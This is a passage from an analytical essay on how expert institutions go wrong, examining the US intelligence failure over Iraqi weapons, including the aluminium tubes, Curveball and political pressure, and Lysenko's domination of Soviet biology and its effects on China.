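| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and could have a bomb within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons, and mobile factories to make more (high confidence) | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991 and 1992, no sign of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq has weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, and is making more (high confidence) | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991, no credible sign of later production |
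| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the range allowed by the United Nations | Correct |

### The mistake of 1990

The agencies had made the opposite mistake before, underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one and had hidden a large programme from them. They had also thought that Iraq might have made 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected, Iraq admitted to having made 30,165 litres.

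Analysts therefore had good reason to suspect Iraq, and the Commission doesn't fault them for starting from that suspicion. But because they all started from it, an error in it would affect how every agency interpreted each new piece of evidence, which is one way correlated error arises.

For some years the agencies separated what they suspected from what they knew. After United Nations inspectors left in 1998, analysts worried about what Iraq might do, but in December 2000 they still reported that it did not appear to have taken major steps towards a nuclear weapon. A shipment of aluminium tubes and an informant code-named Curveball then changed their assessments.

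### The aluminium tubes

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge concentrates that isotope by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder, the rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms gather at the wall. The rotor has to be very strong or it will burst. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, an aluminium alloy strong enough for rotors. United Nations rules barred Iraq from having tubes of that alloy and size because they could be used as rotors.

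The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket 81 millimetres across.

Existing records showed that the tubes suited the rocket. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors that it made the Nasser 81 from the same alloy. The tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions as the ones Iraq was now trying to buy, including wall thickness. The Energy Department circulated these dimensions in August 2001.

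The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. Its two main rocket analysts told the Commission that they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, or the manufacturing tolerances of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied and of similar American ones. At least fourteen countries made rockets from the alloy.

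The CIA's analysts grew more confident because the Center, the national authority on conventional weapons, had ruled out rockets. They deferred to it in the way Hardwig described as ordinary between experts, but this failed because the Center hadn't done the work needed to support its judgment. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian rocket's specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002, reasoning that the specifications were unnecessary because the tubes were for centrifuges.

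The CIA asked Oak Ridge, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, to test whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge reported that they could enrich uranium, but poorly. Before 1991, Iraq had built a prototype with German help that used carbon-fibre rotors and had four to five times the capacity. To make enough uranium for one bomb a year, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines with the aluminium rotors. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country had ever run in a secret programme.

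The CIA answered that Iraq would build the kind of centrifuge it was able to make. It argued that the tubes resembled the rotors in two old designs, and that aluminium rotors were the only kind Iraq had made without much foreign help. The Energy Department replied that one design had never worked beyond a pilot plant, and that the tubes' walls were too thick for the other. Iraq would have had to rework the tubes heavily, which would have wasted the tight tolerances it was paying for.

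All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed policymakers. This was true but proved little, because a fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and strong aluminium tubes were to be expected whether they were for rockets or centrifuges. The tubes' exact match with an existing rocket was evidence that they were for rockets, because it would have been a strange coincidence if they were for centrifuges.

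Some analysts made a worse mistake in interpreting Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq would have said this if it was true, and also if it was hiding a centrifuge programme, so the claim should not have changed anyone's opinion. The CIA and the Army's analysts called it a "cover story" and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear programme, so no answer from Iraq could have counted against their theory.

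The rocket explanation also left some questions open. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had made earlier rockets from tubes that fell short of the standards it later demanded, and that shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq. The investigators attributed this largely to an inefficient bureaucracy and to frightened engineers, who tightened the specifications to look effective or to avoid blame for rejected tubes and parts. A careful analyst in 2002 could have thought rockets much more likely without being sure.

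### A majority that disagreed with itself

The State Department's small intelligence office, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), was the only participant to reject the Estimate's main nuclear judgement. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and thought the evidence as a whole showed at most a limited effort by Iraq to rebuild its nuclear programme. The agencies agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years of work to make enough material for a bomb, but INR saw no compelling reason to believe that this work had begun.

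The Energy Department rejected the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. Unlike INR, it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, was regrouping its nuclear scientists and had supposedly looked for uranium in Africa.

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
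|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |

The Estimate's phrase "most agencies" counted the agencies' conclusions and concealed their separate judgments about centrifuges and the other evidence, so the reader saw only a large majority. A reader who trusted the Energy Department about centrifuges and the CIA about the weakness of the other evidence would have agreed with INR.

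The Energy Department's position was the weakest of the three. Iraq hadn't obtained the machines, and the department conceded that nothing tied the magnets to nuclear work. Its analyst told the Commission that nobody had pressured the department, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

### One informant, about a hundred reports

The biological claim came from an Iraqi chemical engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, in the Los Angeles Times, identified the foreign intelligence service handling him as Germany's. That service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's spy agency, but refused to let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. He described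 mobile factories that made biological agents and a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

The Estimate's authors attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, and three of them had supplied one report each.

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA declared him a fabricator in May 2004 |
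| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Took back his claim in October 2003 |
| A defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002, before the Estimate |
| A fourth source | 1 | The CIA never learned who had given this source the information |

Reports from the same person don't corroborate each other, but the reports that analysts received from the CIA's own spies often didn't show whether several came from one person. The Defense Intelligence Agency had announced that the exile group's defector was a fabricator but hadn't withdrawn his report, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. By July 2002, his information was being used again.

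The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check Curveball. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his account detailed and technically sound. That made it plausible, but a chemical engineer could also have invented an account with those qualities.

Several warning signs suggested that Curveball might be unreliable. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English, although he supposedly spoke none. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite pictures. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service, although inclined to believe much of what he said, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of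 fabricators. According to a CIA division chief, a German intelligence officer told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up.

The CIA also told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by the inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the factories. But failing to find the factories can never be a reason to believe in them, and it should make an analyst less sure that they exist. If a hypothetical analyst is 80% sure that the factories exist, and a search would have a 30% chance of finding them if they did, one fruitless search should lower the 80% to about 74%, and five independent ones to about 40%. The drop should be smaller if Iraq was very good at hiding things.

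After the invasion, investigators established that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme started, and had been abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. His supposed colleagues had never heard of him. The Commission reports the CIA's theory that he lied to get permanent asylum. The Commission found no evidence that the exile group or anyone else had prompted him to lie.

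### How assumptions became findings

Errors about one kind of weapon spread to assessments of others. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Then Curveball's reports on biological weapons came in. They contained nothing about chemical weapons, but the analysts reasoned that a country that was making and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

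The figure of up to 500 tonnes came mostly from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and from estimates of what its factories could produce. The claim that Iraq had made much of this in the past year came from satellite pictures of lorries at ammunition depots. Analysts saw more activity there in 2002 than before and thought Iraq was moving chemical shells. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had increased. Much of the apparent rise in activity may have come from having more pictures. The agency that interprets the pictures later decided that the lorries were probably on ordinary maintenance and supply runs.

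The Commission calls this "layering", where analysts build one judgement on another and leave out the uncertainty of the first. For example, if a judgement depends on three steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, it is only about 51% likely. An analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will call it 80% likely.

Many Western intelligence services believed that Iraq had the weapons, which added to the appearance of agreement. Defenders of the American agencies later cited this. But the services had been sharing reports, and sometimes analysis, without identifying the original sources, so several of them could have been repeating the same informant's claims to one another. On the aluminum tubes, physical evidence they could judge for themselves, the British were more cautious than most American agencies, and the Australians kept changing their minds.

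### How doubt was lost on the way up

The full Estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and many readers probably relied on the key judgements at the front. The Estimate said twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before adding an important qualification on page 13, that the agencies knew even less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. It didn't explain what "high" or "moderate" confidence meant, or say that analysts had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had.

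In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, when no classified Estimate existed to base it on. The Council then prepared the paper and a classified Estimate separately. When its staff later tried to reconcile them, phrases such as "we assess" were lost from the public paper's key judgements, so that opinions read like facts.

The president also received short articles on Iraq in his daily intelligence briefing. The Commission saw a limited selection of these articles and thought them worse than the Estimate. Their headlines were alarming, they left little room for doubt, and several could rely on the same source without saying so. One official's question could prompt more articles on the same subject, and other officials might take the number of articles as a sign of how serious the matter was.

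Some of the doubts about the tubes reached senior policymakers. The CIA told them that the agencies disagreed, and the summary written for the president included INR's dissent. Carl Ford, the head of INR, said he had raised it with senior officials before the invasion.

At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She pointed out that his information had improved while he needed help with resettlement and had dried up once he had his papers. A CIA weapons analyst defended him just as strongly. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the objections in his summary.

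The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, addressed the United Nations on 5 February 2003. He says he also mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet told the Commission that they remembered no such warnings. Powell had spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech, but he kept the claim about mobile factories. Nobody told him that one of his sources had been officially declared a fabricator.

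Part of the problem was that few people knew both how much the biological case depended on Curveball and what was wrong with him as a source. The division chief at first thought his lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the case had plenty of other support. People who knew how much depended on Curveball say they didn't know about the problems with him. Some of the CIA's weapons analysts knew both things and still believed him.

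### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002. Before the invasion they reported no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, although they couldn't account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets.

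The IAEA also discredited the story about African uranium, which came from a foreign intelligence service's reports of a contract for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tonnes. The documents reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and INR warned that month that they might be forgeries. The CIA's analysts took months to obtain copies, and President Bush referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. When the IAEA received the documents, it saw at once that they were fakes. They had wrong titles, misspelled words, an out-of-date legal reference and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

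The inspectors needed no secret source to check the papers. They could also visit buildings that American analysts knew only from photographs, so by early 2003 they were a second, fairly independent authority on Iraq's weapons, and they disagreed with the American agencies. Their findings couldn't prove that Iraq had no such weapons, but they should have made the agencies less confident. Yet in February 2003 the CIA was listing 21 biological agents that Iraq might use.

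### Honest failure or political pressure?

The Commission told President Bush that the analysts had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". Every analyst it questioned denied changing a judgement under political pressure. On this account, the case would be an honest failure in this report's terms.

The finding is limited because the president's order did not authorise the commissioners to study how policymakers used the intelligence, and witnesses did not testify under oath. Analysts also cannot reliably report their own bias because, as Koppl argued, incentives can influence people without their noticing. In a 2004 survey of the CIA's weapons analysis centre, 7% of analysts said they had personally seen someone change a judgement to suit a customer's preference, and 17% said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% of CIA analysts overall.

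After the war, two analysts who pressed the centre to correct itself had to leave the centre. This shows how the CIA treated dissent in late 2003, when it had its reputation to protect, but is weaker evidence of how it treated dissent in 2002.

The timing is evidence against political pressure as the source of the belief. The agencies raised their estimates in 2000 because of Curveball's reports, under the previous president, and the CIA judged in 2001 that the tubes were centrifuge parts. But the agencies' wording became more certain later. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq was producing biological agents, and that they couldn't confirm it. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. Between those dates, the agencies had received only three reports supporting Curveball, one of them from a source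 who had been declared a fabricator.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the official inquiries overestimated how much better methods would have helped. Saddam Hussein had owned these weapons, used chemical ones and obstructed inspectors, so the inference that he still had them was more plausible than any alternative. Jervis thought better analysis would mostly have led to the same conclusion with less confidence. He also doubted that political pressure explained much, since governments that opposed the war believed in the weapons too. The Commission is closer to this view than its harsh language suggests. It accepts that even a proper study of Iraqi politics would probably not have changed the conclusion, and it mainly criticizes the agencies for not admitting how little they knew.

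Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. Analysts knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome, so nobody had to give an order. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders put this kind of pressure on intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need intelligence to win support for it.

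The history of the Estimate gives Pillar some support. The White House asked for a public paper in May 2002, and the agencies wrote a classified assessment only after a senator asked for one in September. Three Democratic senators also complained that officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly sending them back to revise their judgements. The Commission considers hard questioning legitimate, even from officials who dislike the answer. That is fair if they question welcome answers just as hard. Nobody seems to have asked about Curveball the way analysts were asked about their doubts on Iraq, but the Commission's mandate kept it from settling the point.

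Britain held separate inquiries. Lord Butler's review (2004) found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry (2016) was more critical, finding that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that the intelligence chiefs should have told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the intelligence had not established the threat beyond doubt. It too found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

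Brian Jones, the chief weapons specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, tried to register his doubts at the time, mostly without success. In a 2010 review of his memoir, the Federation of American Scientists described an intelligence process that had declined into propaganda, a much harsher judgment than either inquiry made.

The two explanations fit different parts of the record. The memory of 1990, Curveball and careless technical work are enough to explain why the agencies believed in the weapons. They don't explain as well why confidence rose so much faster than the evidence in 2002, or why the Energy Department endorsed a conclusion with so little support. The government plainly wanted a case for war, which is probably part of the reason for both.

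### The same agencies in Libya

In December 2003 Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors in, which made it possible to check the same agencies' judgements about a second secretive state. The Commission calls their work on Libya mostly a success. The agencies knew fairly accurately what nuclear equipment Libya had and were right that it had chemical weapons.

The big difference was the evidence. American intelligence had penetrated the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who was supplying Libya, so it had direct information about what Libya was buying. It had no comparable source in Iraq. The Commission also found that analysts working on Libya were generally willing to change their minds when new information came in.

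Analysts still tended to overestimate Libya's weapons programs. They estimated that Libya had up to about 100 tonnes of mustard gas, but it declared 24. They also thought it could have enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007. This was unrealistic because they equated buying equipment with being able to use it.

Libya is a weaker test of the agencies' judgement than it looks, because it did have nuclear and chemical programmes, and analysts who assumed the worst would have been right about both. The closest parallel to Iraq is Libya's suspected biological programme. Most analysts believed it existed, but inspectors found no trace of it. The Commission calls that judgement unconfirmed, and the Arms Control Association thinks it was probably wrong. The comparison supports the view that direct evidence protects against a bad assumption, but it doesn't show that the agencies could recognise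 a country that had no weapons programmes. It also doesn't separate the effects of bad evidence from those of political pressure, since nobody needed the intelligence on Libya to justify an invasion.

### Reforms and recent disputes

The agencies changed some procedures quickly. By 2005 an agency had to vouch for any source it supplied before an Estimate could use that source, and the CIA had begun to give analysts fuller descriptions of its informants. The Defense Intelligence Agency now reissued a fabricator's reports with a warning attached. Correcting the old judgements took longer. In March 2005, two years after the invasion, the CIA had still not published a new assessment of the tubes.

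A 2004 law required the agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, set common standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate assumptions from evidence, consider alternatives and say when a judgement has changed. A 2015 revision assigned probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and required analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement. These rules directly address the faults of the 2002 Estimate. They also require analysis to be independent of political considerations, which is much harder to enforce.

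In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, on the ground that the gang was acting for Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the government was probably not directing the gang. According to the *New York Times*, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that it could not be used against Gabbard or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics accused her of politicising it.

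A second dispute followed in June 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in a preliminary report that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, although Trump had said they destroyed it. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his post in August. The administration gave no detailed reason, so it is not certain that the report led to his removal, but analysts elsewhere in the government almost certainly noticed that one followed the other.

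## Lysenko and Soviet biology

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who denied that genes exist and promised quick increases in harvests. With Joseph Stalin's support he took control of agricultural research in the late 1930s, and in 1948 the government made his doctrine compulsory for all biologists. He kept much of his power until 1964. Many of his critics lost their jobs, and the secret police arrested or shot some of them. By contrast, American analysts who doubted the case against Iraq before the 2003 invasion could put their dissent in writing.

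Soviet biologists knew that Lysenko was wrong, and for years they said so in print. The question is how his error lasted so long despite their objections.

### What Lysenko claimed and what geneticists held

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower. In regions with hard frosts, much of it dies before spring. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seeds, then sowing them in spring. He called this vernalisation, and plants grown from treated seeds can flower the same summer.

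American, Russian and German researchers had studied the technique since the 19th century without seeing higher yields, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). According to Memorial University's *TD Lysenko (1898 - 1976)*, Lysenko claimed gains of as much as 15% for wheat without running controlled experiments.

Lysenko also believed that chilling a plant changed its heredity, so that its descendants would inherit the change. This is the old idea that parents pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. With Isai Prezent, the head of the Society of Marxist Biologists, he turned it into a general doctrine, which held that genes did not exist and that a breeder could "retrain" a plant by changing its surroundings. They called the doctrine Michurinism, after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main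 ideas had nothing in common with theirs.

Geneticists held that parents pass on separate units called genes, which lie on the chromosomes. Cold affects how a plant develops but does not change its genes, so the offspring of chilled winter wheat need chilling again. To get a better variety, a breeder has to cross plants and select among their descendants for several generations. Lysenko's supporters called the geneticists' view "Mendelism-Morganism-Weismannism". Gregor Mendel had worked out the rules of inheritance in peas, Thomas Hunt Morgan had shown that genes lie on chromosomes, and August Weismann had argued that changes to the body don't reach the reproductive cells.

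In 1947 Lysenko added that plants of the same species don't compete with one another. Most biologists thought this absurd, since two wheat plants side by side need the same light and water.

Epigenetics is the study of chemical marks that change how genes work without changing the genes themselves. Plants pass some of these marks to their offspring, and some Russian writers now say that epigenetics has vindicated Lysenko. But his retraining required traits inherited this way to be adaptive, and *The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context* reports no evidence so far that they are.

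### From a promising technique to an official one

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries for breeding, and in 1929 he became president of the new Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko did his early work in Azerbaijan, at a station belonging to Vavilov's plant institute. The station's head, a specialist in agricultural statistics, encouraged him.

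That work was respectable and fitted what plant physiologists then knew, as the historian Nils Roll-Hansen showed in *The Lysenko Effect* (described in Jon Turney's review, *Why dogma into science won't go*, Times Higher Education, 2005). An early visitor to the station thought Lysenko "fearless and undoubtedly talented", but also uneducated and extremely egotistical.

In November 1929 four senior plant scientists wrote in an agricultural newspaper that vernalisation was promising and that the government should test it thoroughly before farms adopted it. The government ignored the call for testing and ordered farms to start using it in 1931. A few seasons of trials would have taken very little time and money compared with what was lost later.

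The Soviet government wanted better crops quickly. Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms and seizing their grain, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety. Lysenko said he could do it in two or three, so the government preferred him. His peasant background also helped, since the Party wanted to replace the old educated class with people like him. After the famine, the agriculture commissar told Vavilov to give Lysenko his full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

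### How the failures stopped showing

To test whether chilling seeds raises yields, an experimenter divides a field into plots, randomly chooses which get chilled seed, and compares the harvests. Random assignment tends to even out differences in soil and weather. Lysenko rejected statistics. *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), by the historian David Joravsky, describes how he relied instead on questionnaires that collective farms filled in.

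Questionnaires can show a large gain from a useless treatment even if nobody lies. Suppose vernalisation does nothing, but yields on a farm's treated and untreated fields differ by chance, and these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the yield. About half the farms will see a gain, and if only those farms return their forms, the average reported gain will be about 12%.

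Farm chairmen also had reasons to lie. A chairman who reported that vernalisation had failed could be blamed for the failure, at a time when "wrecking" was a common criminal charge. If he reported success, the district officials above him had good news to send to Moscow.

Some scientists did run controlled trials of vernalisation. In 1936 the breeder Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues published several years of results, and the average gain was close to nothing. By then farms had found vernalisation very laborious, and it could reduce germination. Soyfer (2001) says Lysenko began to falsify his results to convince the government that he was useful.

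Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. A bad result then counted as evidence of sabotage, much as American analysts later took failed weapons searches in Iraq as evidence that the weapons were well hidden. Lysenko also kept making new promises, so by the time anyone could check one, the government was already waiting for the next.

The government then began to dismiss and kill people who could have checked Lysenko's claims. It dismissed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935. At a meeting in April 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were giving him too little support, and soon afterwards the secret police shot the president and two of his deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 members. The Great Purge killed many people in those years who had nothing to do with Lysenko, so his complaints can't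 account for all of these deaths. But he gained from them, and in 1938 he became the academy's president.

In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the prime minister, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that this complaint prompted his arrest in 1940. Vavilov died of starvation in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over his Institute of Genetics, and a former student who had changed sides took over the plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. Lysenko and Prezent already had their own journal, *Yarovizatsiya* ("Vernalisation"), where they could publish without having to satisfy hostile referees.

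Even so, universities went on teaching genetics, and after the war plant breeders and other biologists sent the Party's Central Committee many complaints about Lysenko. Foreign geneticists took their side. Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had moved from Russia to the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books in 1946 so that his colleagues could judge it for themselves. Stalin couldn't fire an American professor, but the Cold War allowed Lysenko to use foreign support to present Soviet geneticists as disloyal.

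### The session of August 1948

For a while Lysenko seemed to be losing. Leading biologists criticised his views at two conferences at Moscow State University, in November 1947 and February 1948. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official who supervised the sciences, joined the critics. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, argues that the outcome was still open. The Party had invited scientists to hold "creative disputes", with politicians as referees. Lysenko had almost lost the first round when he wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov.

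Borinskaya and colleagues think that Lysenko was bound to win. They quote a letter of 31 October 1947 in which Stalin told him that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one. The letter supports their view because Stalin wrote it almost six months before Zhdanov's speech. But Zhdanov's father was one of the most powerful men in the Party, and if even Zhdanov didn't know that Stalin had made up his mind, the biologists can't have known either.

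Stalin had several reasons to side with Lysenko. He himself believed that acquired characteristics could be inherited. Another famine had killed about 2 million people after the war, and he needed both a remedy and someone to blame. In late 1946 he had given Lysenko 200 grams of seed of branching wheat, a type with divided ears. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed, but he promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare, at a time when ordinary wheat was yielding 700 to 800.

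On the night of 27 July 1948, Lysenko went to the Kremlin to get Stalin's approval for a speech on the state of Soviet biology, according to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003). Stalin edited the speech personally, and Lysenko delivered it on 31 July to about 700 people at a session of the agricultural academy. Lysenko had kept the preparations secret, and most of his critics weren't there.

Of the 56 people who spoke, eight defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it. One of them pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, and the Party expelled him.

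From then on, agreement among thousands of Soviet biologists was not evidence about biology, because it reflected a single source, the Central Committee.

Some of the agreement was also false, and this helped Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the session that he had followed Michurinist principles. Other leading breeders made similar claims while continuing to work as Vavilov had taught them. This saved their research but gave Lysenko the credit for it. An official who checked the results would have found good new wheat that Lysenko's doctrine seemed to have produced.

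### What the country lost

On 23 August 1948 the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought against Michurinism. That autumn alone, 127 teachers lost their posts, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions after the session. Most of the killings had happened earlier, during the Purge and the years around Vavilov's arrest, but at least three biologists took their own lives after the session.

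The Academy of Sciences, which was separate from Lysenko's academy and more prestigious, lost fewer people. Its president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother. He publicly accepted Lysenko's doctrine, and in return the Party let him deal with the academy's geneticists internally. In his diary he wrote that it was all "so sad and shameful".

Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments. No new genetics textbook appeared until 1963. A government that controls the syllabus, like one that sets rules on what AI models may say, influences people before they know there is anything to dispute. Students who learned Michurinism in the 1950s went on to teach it, and Lysenko's followers still ran some agricultural faculties after he lost power.

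Lysenko's effect on harvests is much harder to establish. He didn't cause the famine of 1932–1933, which came from collectivisation, grain seizures and drought. Vernalisation wasted labour and seed, but nobody can give a reliable total, partly because farms had reason to falsify the reports it would be based on. The American biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin, both Marxists, argued in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985) that Soviet yields in this period show no sign of a disaster. Their argument is a fair warning against exaggeration, but it doesn't clear Lysenko, because yields also depend on fertiliser, machinery and weather, and because breeders like Luk'ianenko were still using genetics.

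The greater loss may be the crops that Soviet breeders never developed. Lysenko opposed the inbreeding that hybrid maize depends on, while American farmers were switching to hybrids and harvesting much more.

### Close planting and deep ploughing in China

Chinese officials imported Lysenko's doctrine after the Communist victory of 1949. C. C. Li, a geneticist in Beijing, translated the same book as Dobzhansky. According to *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li*, he left the country in March 1950, saying that a geneticist had to either declare loyalty to Lysenkoism or escape. The government officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 but soon began persecuting geneticists again, along with other scientists.

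In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Peasants had to sow crops far more densely than usual, on Lysenko's principle that plants of the same species don't compete. They also had to plough very deep, on the theory that deeper roots would make bigger plants. Jasper Becker's *Hungry Ghosts* (1996) traced deep ploughing to Terentiy Maltsev, a Soviet follower of Lysenko. Dense sowing used up seed and left the plants short of light and nutrients, and deep ploughing took a lot of labour and could bury the fertile topsoil.

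The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people and perhaps 30 to 40 million. Offord, in *Stamping Out Science, 1948*, writes that historians widely accept close planting as a contributing cause. The government also moved farm workers into industry and took grain before peasants could keep any for food or seed. *Aftershock* describes how local officials reported harvests that didn't exist and the state raised its demands to match. In Anhui province the official death rate rose from 0.91% in 1957 to 6.86% in 1960.

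The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that diverting resources from farming caused 33% of the collapse in China's grain output during the Great Leap Forward, and excessive procurement about 28%. All other causes, including the weather and bad farming methods, account for less than 40%. False reports probably did more harm than false biology, because the state relied on them when it took grain. The reports also hid the failure of the new farming methods, as false reports had in the Soviet Union.

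### Protest and fall

Lysenko's position weakened before Stalin died. His branching wheat didn't produce the yields he had promised, and people told Stalin so. In 1951 the Party expelled Prezent, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise Lysenko's views on species. But after Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields.

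In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists wrote it, but many of the signers came from other fields. They included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all future Nobel laureates, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. The government couldn't easily call the people who built its bombs and rockets enemies of the state. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, though he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser and got the post back for a year in 1961.

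In 1956 and 1957, physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences also set up genetics laboratories, which gave geneticists somewhere to work outside Lysenko's control. Ptushenko (2021) credits leading mathematicians, physicists and chemists with a major part in the revival of Soviet genetics.

The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In 1965 Lysenko lost his Institute of Genetics, and a commission of the Academy of Sciences inspected his experimental farm near Moscow and found that he had misrepresented the results of his cattle breeding. The inspection took months, and scientists could have done a similar one at any time in the previous 30 years if the government had allowed it.

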